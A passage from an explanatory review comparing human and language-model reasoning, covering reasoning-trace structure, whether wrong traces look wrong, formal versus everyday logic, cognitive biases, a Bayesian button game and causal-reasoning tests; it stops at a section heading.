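The problem about the friend suggests a more mundane reason for these two differences. It addresses the reader as "you" and describes your hurt feelings. A person can answer as the one who is hurt, while a model trained as an assistant treats the story as a user's. Some of people's lead in self-awareness may therefore reflect who the problem seems to be about rather than a better sense of what they know.

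A larger difference appears when problems are less structured. From story problems to case analyses, people's scores for goal management and self-awareness rose slightly, by 0.08 and 0.12, while the models' scores fell by 0.38 and 0.16. Verification scores fell by 0.76 for models and 0.16 for people, and evaluation scores fell by 0.72 for models and 0.08 for people. The researchers suggest that models learned to check themselves in training that rewards checkable answers, so they check less when there is nothing to recompute. This matters to anyone considering letting a model make a decision, since many decisions are more like case analyses than arithmetic problems.

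The researchers also report that models most often start building a solution before describing the problem. Forward chaining was the most common first element, opening 36% of traces for problems with a fixed procedure and 45% for diagnosis problems. Successful reasoning structures for both kinds of problem began instead with selective attention. Physics experts likewise start by identifying the principles behind a problem, whereas novices work from its surface features.

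But those percentages come from the large collection, which has no human traces. In the smaller matched set, models and people differ less sharply. On story problems, the successful topologies of both began with forward chaining. On case analyses, the typical topologies of both began with logical coherence and included selective attention among the first three elements. So there is better evidence that starting too soon distinguishes typical model traces from successful ones than that it distinguishes models from people.

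### Whether wrong reasoning looks wrong

If a model's reasoning visibly deteriorated when it was about to give a wrong answer, readers could catch the mistake without knowing the answer themselves. The researchers conclude that models' traces reveal failure less clearly than people's, mainly because wrong model traces stay coherent. Their own figures support only part of that conclusion. These are average scores, adjusted for length, on the 30 shared problems:

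| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

As the first row shows, coherence dropped a lot when people got the answer wrong but barely dropped when models did. People also revealed their difficulties in remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Metacognitive controls made up 25% of the labelled reasoning in wrong human traces and 17% in right ones, whereas the models' share did not differ significantly between the two.

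The next two rows show the opposite pattern, with verification and evaluation falling much further in wrong model traces than in wrong human ones. Wrong model traces also contained less backtracking and self-awareness, and a larger share of their reasoning consisted of abstraction and relating concepts to each other. A reader would find few contradictions in these traces but could notice that checks were missing.

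The averages imply that about 80% of the model traces were right, which leaves only about 90 wrong ones. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.79 for verification means that at least one right trace in six, or at least 60 traces, contained no check. If someone rejected every trace without a check, at least four in ten of the rejected traces would therefore be right.

The mix of problems may also explain some of the drop. Models check much less in case analyses than in story problems, so if more of their wrong answers came from case analyses, the traces with wrong answers would contain fewer checks for that reason alone.

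The human results have a different weakness, because GPT-4.1 judged both whether answers were right and how coherent the reasoning was. It compared each answer with a reference, which was a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for questions without a checkable answer. GPT-4.1 could rate a rambling spoken answer worse than a polished written reference partly because it rambles. Some of the link between incoherence and error in people may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The average score of 1.02 on this scale also means that coherence was partly present, so "falling apart" would be too strong a description.

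The 15 models are also a limited sample. All were open-weight, and several were small. They did not include DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate text model in the large collection, or the leading commercial models, whose raw traces outsiders usually can't read.

Other evidence does support the idea that coherent prose is a language model's default. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten students who talked while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so the study tests how language models imitate thinking aloud, not what reasoning traces look like.

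GPT-4.1 was bad at imitating students thinking aloud. After a student said "Two atoms", it produced a full worked solution with formulas, and it did much the same after "Let's get the second hint". Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what had come before. Giving it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback widened the gap in coherence. Borchers and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn from experts' polished solutions and aren't interrupted by the limits of working memory.

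The overconfidence in the paper's title refers to GPT-4.1's overestimates of how well students would do. Borchers and colleagues asked the model how likely each student was to get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, but GPT-4.1's average estimate was 69%, and 83% when it had the extra information. It could barely tell the steps a student would get right from the others. This suggests that a model can describe someone's thinking fluently yet be poor at predicting where that person will fail, though it doesn't show how confident a model is in its own answers.

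Readers who see only a model's final output have even less information about its reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in internal traces and outputs using a scheme from education that distinguishes, for example, remembering, applying and evaluating. Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the internal traces but only 5.4% of those in the output. An answer that shows no checks may therefore have come from a trace with many.

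### Where the checks come in a mathematical trace

A study of people doing mathematics suggests that when they check their work matters, as well as whether they check it. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld, who studied mathematics education, analysed hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes such as reading, analysing, exploring and verifying, and found that success depended on how people managed their knowledge as well as how much they had.

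In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied these episodes to 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. They used eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor (remarks about how the work is going) and answer. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences. People also labelled 7,067 of them, and its labels matched theirs 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement was far higher than in Ozeki and colleagues' study, perhaps because eight stages of solving a maths problem are easier to tell apart.

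In the reasoning models' traces, reading, analysis and planning came mostly near the start, calculation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end. DeepSeek-R1 used 9% of its tokens for exploring and 10% for verifying, compared with 3% and 5% for GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. The study labelled no human solvers, so the resemblance to a sensible person's approach is untested. The labels were also designed for human work, so they would describe a model's work in human terms however it was produced.

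Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five reasoning models to see which patterns went with right answers. A large share of exploring was the strongest sign of a wrong answer. Right answers were more likely when the model followed exploring by taking stock of its progress or analysing the problem again, and less likely when it went straight to verifying or answering. Verifying was associated with right answers overall, but with wrong answers when the idea being verified was half-formed. The analysis did not include the difficulty of the problem, so some of these patterns may reflect hard problems, which produce both more exploring and more errors.

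A reader would also need to know how the particular model usually reasons. On 50 grade-school problems, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 56% of its tokens for verification, while DeepSeek-R1 used 8%. A long series of checks from Qwen3 may therefore reflect little more than the model's usual behavior.

A comparison of R1 with its smallest student, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it, is stronger evidence against inferring reliability from a resemblance to human reasoning. The student divided its tokens among the eight episodes much as R1 did, with 13% for exploring and 11% for verifying. Yet on the large set of text problems in the 28-element study, the student was right 36% of the time and R1 84%. The two studies used different problems, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. A small model can learn to follow the same sequence of steps as a careful solver without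 becoming nearly as accurate.

### Telling a model to reason in a better order

An experiment in the 28-element study tests structure more directly, by checking whether a model answers better when told to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. For each of 11 types of problem, the researchers took the structure of successful traces in the large collection, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and placed those before the question. For a dilemma, the model had to isolate the conflicting values, generate ways to resolve the conflict, and then consider where each would lead.

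They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type, and the effect depended on how capable the model already was.

| Models | Change in accuracy, all types (percentage points) | Change on ill-structured problems |
|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | +5.3 | +9.7 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Five least accurate | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The five best models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas and 8.4 on case analyses. The researchers conclude that capable models have useful ways of reasoning that they use only when told to. The weaker models may have struggled to follow a long plan while solving the problem.

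The average gain across all 15 models was only 0.9 points. On decision-making problems, in which the solver picks one option from a set and justifies the choice, average accuracy fell by 5.1 points, and even the best five models gained nothing.

The large gain on dilemmas is also hard to interpret. By the study's definition, a dilemma has no solution that satisfies everyone, so "accuracy" means that GPT-4.1 rated the answer at least as good as Claude's. Claude also wrote the instructions, which were 1,215 words long for dilemmas. Answers that followed them may have resembled Claude's more closely, or may just have been more thorough. The main comparison was with no guidance, so it can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of a long, detailed prompt.

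Even if the gains are real, they don't show that more humanlike reasoning is more reliable, because the topologies came from successful model traces. Although the successful topologies of people and models had five of their seven elements in common on the 30 shared problems, the researchers suggest that these elements reflect what the problems require of any reasoner. De Varda's group gave a similar explanation for the match in effort. Neither explanation shows whether people and models will go wrong in the same places.

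### Traces that read like a debate

Some traces resemble a conversation more than one person's train of thought. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate a debate between different points of view. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both reasoning models, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling them.

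Controlling for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They were also 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. In a chemistry problem, R1's trace contradicted its own earlier assumption with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3's trace for the same problem contained no such disagreement, and its answer was wrong.

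The judge also divided traces into separate voices with their own personalities and expertise. It found seven in a trace about rewriting one sentence, including a "semantic fidelity checker" who objected to added ideas. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of how many people were speaking closely tracked the real numbers. But a trace comes from one model, so there is no true number of voices to check the judge's count against, and the judge might find several voices in anyone's rough notes.

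The evidence that these habits help is stronger, because it comes from experiments. Kim and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a small model distilled from R1, they found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

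That doubling is weaker evidence about conversation than it seems. Kim and colleagues chose this pattern from many candidates. When they strengthened conversational patterns picked at random, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random non-conversational ones. Strengthening the surprise pattern also added nearly six checks to the average trace. A simpler explanation is that "Oh!", like "wait", makes the model recheck what it has written.

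The researchers also trained a small model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the correct format. Questions and conflicts still became more frequent in its reasoning. In another experiment, they first taught models to imitate either dialogues or monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, a Qwen model taught with dialogues reached 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one taught with monologues. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. A conversational style can therefore help small models learn, although a Qwen model taught with neither eventually caught up with the one taught with dialogues.

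None of this shows whether the traces resemble human thought, because Kim and colleagues had no recordings of individual people thinking aloud. They compared the traces with research on groups and with theories that treat private thought as an internal conversation. A direct comparison could use the nearly 5,000 recordings described in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), in which people play the Game of 24, a version of Countdown. That paper also found that language models could code the steps in these recordings almost as consistently as people could. Applying Kim and colleagues' judge to the recordings would show whether people also question and contradict themselves as they play, and how many voices it identifies in each recording.

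## Controlled tests of logic, bias and evidence gathering

On some problems, people usually give a different answer from the one that a norm of good reasoning recommends. A model can give either answer or do something else.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) sorted models' answers this way, using questions psychologists had designed for people. One pair of questions comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, a participant receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the certain $500. In the second, the participant receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people choose the gamble, even though both questions offer the same final outcomes, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

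Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, allows either the safe option or the gamble but requires the same choice in both questions. A model that chooses the safe option in the first question and the gamble in the second makes the usual human mistake, and the reverse pattern breaks the same rule.

Bini and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period, before reasoning models. On six questions about preferences, like the pair above, Claude 2 gave the human answer once and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. On ten questions about beliefs, such as probability estimates, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right twice and Gemini 1.5 Pro was right every time. The more advanced models' answers were therefore more human-like on preferences but less so on beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that human raters' feedback shaped the preferences. Reasoning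 models also went through training that rewards checkable answers, so they may behave differently.

### When logic and everyday sense disagree

Ozeki and colleagues tested reasoning models on 200 items, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference. Each model had to decide whether one statement follows from another and answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". In one item, the premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the proposed conclusion is that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside.

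In classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false:

| 2 + 2 is 5 | There is a blue car outside | If 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The premise rules out the first two rows. The "if" statement is true in the other two, so the conclusion follows whether or not there is a car. In ordinary speech, though, "if" suggests that the first part has something to do with the second. Arithmetic has nothing to do with parked cars, so the everyday answer is no.

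The reasoning models gave the everyday answer to 1.3% of the items with this pattern. Ozeki and colleagues also tested models without reasoning training, which they told to think step by step, and these gave the everyday answer 40% of the time. The same difference appeared in all six patterns where logic and everyday sense disagree:

| Inference | Classical logic | Everyday sense | Everyday answers, reasoning models | Everyday answers, other models |
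|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if it is 5, there is a blue car outside | Yes | No | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Yes | No | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | No | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | No | Yes | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | No | Yes | 16.3% | 38.3% |
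| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | No | Yes | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The cake example is invalid in standard formal logic because "you may have cake or fruit" means only that at least one of them is allowed, which could be the fruit. The reasoning models made no errors on the four patterns where logic and everyday sense agree.

Writing out steps can't be the whole explanation, since the other models did that too. Two of the comparisons were between models with the same base model. On the first two patterns in the table, the reasoning version of Qwen3 gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, and the other version gave it 66.7% of the time. For Olmo, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%. Ozeki and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages of training, which for reasoning models concentrate on mathematics and other formal problems.

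Classical logic is one norm among several, so the result does not necessarily mean that the reasoning models are right and people are wrong. Relevance logic, for example, requires a connection between premises and conclusion, so it rejects the inference about the car. The question may also have sounded like an exam question. Someone who has taken a logic course might well say yes when asked whether one statement "follows from" another, yet never reason that way in everyday life.

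Ozeki and colleagues tested this by telling the models which kind of reasoning to use. When told to use formal logic, the reasoning models did so at least 92% of the time. When told to answer as people naturally would, Olmo and Qwen3 gave the everyday answer on about three quarters of the disputed items, but the two GPT-OSS models on only about half. When the models were told to decide which kind of reasoning was more appropriate, only Olmo chose the everyday answer most of the time. Part of the preference for formal logic therefore comes from how the models interpret the question, but some of it remains even when the instruction makes clear which kind of answer is wanted.

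The "everyday" answers have a weakness too. Ozeki and colleagues based them on what logicians, philosophers and linguists have written about each pattern, without asking any ordinary people. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the items, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the best examples. Real people may not reason as the labels predict. For example, inferring "it is not raining" from "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "the ground is not wet" is labelled acceptable both in logic and in everyday life. Yet most people fail to turn over the 7 in Wason's card task, and seeing why it matters takes much the same step. So the experiment shows that these four open-weight models depart from a scholarly account of everyday reasoning, which is probably close to how people reason but isn't a measurement of it.

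### Whether longer thinking reduces bias

Dual-process theory attributes many human biases to fast thinking and holds that slow thinking can sometimes correct them. If a reasoning trace works like slow thinking, a longer trace should make a model less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tests that prediction on 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases.

Each scenario has two versions that differ only in something that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. In both versions the model chooses from a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is

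*s* = *k* × (average choice in the altered version − average choice in the control version) / (number of options − 1)

where *k* is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people shift. Suppose the average choice on an 11-option scale moves from 5 to 6.6 after the model sees a high number. The score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16. A score of zero means that the irrelevant feature made no difference.

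The researcher gave the scenarios to seven models from four families and compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version. The reasoning models had thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The study collected ten answers to each version of a scenario at each setting and included an extra condition for anchoring, for a total of 12,350 model calls.

The limits only weakly controlled how many tokens the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more as its limit rose, but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest one. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens at all three limits above zero. Thinking could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which averaged between about 1,100 and 1,600 tokens whatever the limit. The researcher therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used.

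No model became reliably less biased as it thought for longer. The reasoning models' bias scores, ignoring direction, averaged 0.031 higher than their counterparts', a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.157). Claude provides the cleanest evidence because the same model ran with and without thinking. Its biases stayed about the same size, but its answers moved further from the human direction, by roughly half a step on an 11-option scale between no thinking and the most thinking.

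These results cover short deliberations. Reasoning models can write far more on a hard problem, and an experiment in which one model wrote about 118 can't show how they perform when they do. The models stopped early even when they had room to continue, perhaps because nothing in these scenarios marked them as difficult.

### Why most of the biases ran backwards

Only anchoring went in the human direction. The *p* values in the table allow for the fact that the researcher tested six biases.

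| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let a number they have just seen pull their estimate towards it | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | 0.227 |
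| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a plan that is failing | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | Treat what comes easily to mind as more likely | −0.035 | 0.256 |

The anchors moved answers by about a sixth of the scale, but the effect size for anchoring was *d* = 1.89, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Here *d* is the average score divided by the spread of the scores across 85 combinations of model, limit and scenario, and it is high because the scores were consistently positive. The 85 combinations reuse the same five scenarios.

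Framing was the only bias that clearly reversed. Unlike people, the models took more risks when options were worded as gains and fewer when they were worded as losses. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment had negative average effects in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias are too few to generalise to new scenarios.

The researcher suggests that training on human preferences may have made models overcorrect for well-known biases. Anchoring could be harder to correct because the misleading number becomes part of the text the model works from, although the experiment doesn't test that.

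In a typical example of loss aversion, most people refuse a bet with an equal chance of winning $110 or losing $100, although accepting it gains $5 on average. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, someone who cared only about average winnings would produce the same reversal on these scenarios as the models did. If the models' answers also followed average winnings, their shift was not an error, even though the score treats every shift as a response to something irrelevant.

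The reversals could also come from the scenarios. All seven models answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so a few unusual ones could shift every model's results in the same direction. Malberg and colleagues, who built the collection that supplied the 30 scenarios, reported that models mostly showed biases in the human direction. They used different models and scored single answers rather than averages of ten, and the researcher could not determine which difference explained the conflicting results.

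### Newer models on similar tests

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang mainly wanted to find out whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce bias, but the single-estimate answers also show how biased the models were to begin with.

For anchoring, Jhang asked about factual quantities after showing the model a number that was either 1.5 times the truth or the truth divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random generator. The anchoring index compares how far apart the estimates are with how far apart the anchors are, using logarithms:

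index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose a tower is 300 metres tall, so the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 after the high anchor and 300 after the low one has an index of 0.095 / 0.811, or about 0.12. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the model's estimates, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

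The average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.039 for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without a reasoning trace, scored 0.946, so its answers almost completely followed a number it had been told was random.

This seems to contradict *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, where every model showed anchoring, most likely because the questions differed. A random number won't mislead someone who already knows the answer, and Jhang's pilot check flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for knowing too many of the answers. A manager's forecast, by contrast, has no known answer for a model to recall. Earlier findings are also mixed. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring and one in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

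The results were clearer on base-rate problems, where the models rarely made an error that people often make. In a typical problem, 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive, along with 990 of the 9,900 who don't have it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 / 1,080 chance, or about 8%, of having the condition. People often give much higher answers because they neglect how rare the condition is. In Jhang's pilot, the models made so few errors that there was almost no bias to reduce.

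The same was partly true of the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Jhang reports that Imannezhad and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5's judgements broke this rule 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people's.

Another reversal appeared in tests of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome had seemed before they learned of it. Jhang told models the outcome, asked them to set it aside, and had them estimate its probability from the original situation. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates than when they had not seen the outcome. When Jhang left out the request to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by about 4 percentage points, which fits the idea that telling a model to ignore something may make it overcorrect.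 But Jhang had planned to test only for the bias people show, and warns that the wording of the question or the models' familiarity with these public test items could also explain the result.

### Remedies that fit in a prompt

A better instruction may help when more thinking does not remove a bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the researcher told models to restate every number in the scenario before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested for it and in five of the seven models.

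The evidence for this remedy is weak. With five scenarios, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Counting how many scenarios improved could not have reached that threshold either, because all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Even if the effect is real, the instruction reduced anchoring by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the average anchoring of 0.163.

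Other remedies have helped with some models and biases but hurt with others, so a prompt's success in one case is little evidence that it will work in another. In Jhang's experiment, asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.039 to 0.197. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors made their answers modestly more rational. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models without reasoning training, using scenarios from the same collection as *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Instructions meant to counter bias made these models much less likely to favour whichever option came first, but lowered their accuracy on anchoring and related judgement tasks by 4.4%.

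### Choosing evidence and drawing conclusions

In all these experiments, the prompt contained everything the model needed. Outside a laboratory, a decision-maker usually has to choose what to look at before drawing a conclusion, as a doctor does when ordering a test. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separately measures skill at choosing evidence and skill at drawing conclusions from it.

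The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button that is more likely to show red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so players can't always press the one they want. Only the final answer earns points.

The best way to draw the conclusion is to apply Bayes' rule. A red result is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the special button as from an ordinary one, and a green result is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Each button therefore starts with a weight of 1, which the player multiplies by 1.8 for every red and by 0.2 for every green. In one 15-round game that Guiomar and colleagues reproduce, the record was:

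| Button | Red | Green | Weight | Probability of being the special button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 44% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 | 29% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |

C showed red most often, but its two greens count heavily against it, so A is the better answer, and it was also the correct one. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B noted that C had been red twice, ignored the rest of the record and chose C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, compared the share of reds for each button and chose A. Comparing shares is still a shortcut, because it would favour a button with one red in one press over a button with nine reds in ten, although the second has a weight about 22 times as high.

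The best way to gather evidence is just as simple. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that a player should always press the available button most likely to be the special one. The player is unlikely to stay on the wrong button for long, because an ordinary button will probably soon show green, which counts strongly against it.

To separate skill at gathering evidence from skill at drawing conclusions, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence each player had gathered. If this figure is below the best possible win rate, the player lost the difference by choosing buttons badly. Any further drop to the player's actual win rate came from drawing the wrong conclusion.

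| Player | Loss from choosing buttons (points) | Loss from drawing conclusions (points) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Average of eight models, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |

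The human figures come from 46 people who each played 100 games. They won about as often as the models with extended reasoning, but win rates alone don't show that the two groups had different weaknesses. People chose what to look at almost perfectly and lost games by misjudging what they had seen, whereas the models judged the evidence well but gathered worse evidence.

The first version of the paper described a mixed effect of written reasoning, which brought models' conclusions closer to people's but left a gap in how they gather evidence. The second version, from November 2026, confirms the gap. Every model lost more than people did through its choice of buttons, and the difference was statistically significant for all of them except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. But the improvement in drawing conclusions is larger than the first version described. With extended reasoning, six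 of the eight models drew conclusions significantly better than people did, and the other two did about as well as people.

Extended reasoning reduced the average loss from conclusions by 10.9 points and the average loss from choosing buttons by 3.0. Choosing buttons left less room for improvement, since GPT-5 without extended reasoning lost only 7.3 points from it even though it pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. But extended reasoning also removed a smaller share of the loss from choosing buttons, less than 40%, compared with nearly 80% of the loss from conclusions.

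The models with extended reasoning mostly chose the most probable button when giving a final answer, but did so much less when deciding what to look at next. This is the best move in both cases, so the rule is no harder to follow when choosing what to look at. Lack of effort does not explain the remaining gap either, since at high effort GPT-OSS-20B wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each choice of button and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

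Some of the differences between people and models may come from how the game was presented to them. The models' prompts contained the full record of presses and colours, which would help anyone draw a conclusion. People used a graphical version that blocked unavailable buttons, whereas models sometimes chose one. When Guiomar and colleagues left out games with invalid presses, extended reasoning still improved the models' conclusions more than their choice of buttons. They also tested only one set of odds, and different odds might reward a different way of exploring. The models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest.

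Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical description to each player's choices. One of its settings measures whether a player gives too much weight to early evidence or forgets it, and another measures how consistently the final choice follows the evidence. With extended reasoning, models' settings moved towards those of people. This is limited evidence of humanlike reasoning, because people's settings were already close to those of a good player in these respects, so a model could move closer to people just by playing better.

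Centaur, a Llama model that its developers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, performed near chance in this game and no better than comparable Llama models. Training on those choices did not give it the strategy that people used in the game.

### When a departure from human habit helps

A model's preference for formal logic is useful for some documents but not others. Suppose a company's policy says that staff may carry over unused leave or take payment for it. Almost everyone would read this as a choice between the two, but a model that applied textbook logic could conclude that the policy does not establish a right to payment, and an employee might lose money as a result. The same strictness would help in checking a proof, where a step that merely sounds natural is a common source of error. Someone who uses a model to interpret rules should tell it that the words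 have their ordinary meaning. That instruction worked only partly for the GPT-OSS models, so the user should also test the model on some cases with known answers.

A reviewer who checks a model only for human biases may miss that framing is shifting its answers in the opposite direction from people's, and conclude that framing has no effect. It is safer to ask the question twice, once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and see whether the answer changes in either direction. For estimates, it is safer to remove any irrelevant figure, such as a previous bid or a seller's asking price, before the model sees it. Base-rate problems call for less caution. When the rates are known, as with a medical test, the model improves on the usual human answer, and a person who overrules it because a probability of 8% feels too low will usually make the decision worse.

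The button game suggests that it matters who selects the evidence. Models did well at drawing conclusions from evidence, which is all a model has to do when it reads a complete file and recommends a decision. People did better at choosing what evidence to gather, so an agent that decides which records to open or which question to ask next may reason correctly from the wrong evidence, and a reviewer who checks only its reasoning would miss the problem. Combining people's choice of buttons with the average reasoning model's conclusions would win about 64% of the time, compared with 61% for people and 60% for models. The 64% figure is a projection, since Guiomar and colleagues did not have people and models play together, and it assumes that models would judge evidence gathered by people as well as they judged their own.

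## Measurements inside models and human brains

A model and a person can reach the same answer by reasoning differently, so researchers also switch off parts of models to see what changes, and record people's brain activity while they solve problems.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday causes and effects. They then disabled parts of some of the models to find out what made the models' answers resemble people's.

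### Soup on the table

In one question, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People and models had to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the stove can't heat soup that isn't on it, but both often chose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove. People also did well on a reversed version, where they learned that the soup got colder and had to say where it had been.

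The 433 questions included many pairs like this, in which a small change made a large difference. Overall, people chose the intended answer 71% of the time. On questions about compass directions, they did better when the landmark was distant, such as a city (64%), than when it was nearby, such as a painting (58%). Distance doesn't affect the right answer, because a painting north of Ali stays north when Ali turns around, just as Chicago does.

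In another set of questions, only the object on the table changed: 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the stew would.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes in reasoning. Someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that this matters to the story and that the stew is about to go on it. That would also explain the coffee result, since people seldom heat coffee on a stove. If so, people are using sensible background knowledge to answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked.

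Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group (70 people according to their results section, 49 according to their methods) and repeated questions that these people had got wrong. People were about 3.8 times as likely to get a repeated question wrong if they had got it wrong the first time, and they wrote justifications for their wrong answers. But the paper describes repeating only the questions that people got wrong, so it is unclear which repeated questions provided the comparison.

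Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. In the set where only the object changed, the correlation was 0.40. As with trace length, the match was much closer for kinds of question than for individual questions.

### Locating the parts that respond to content

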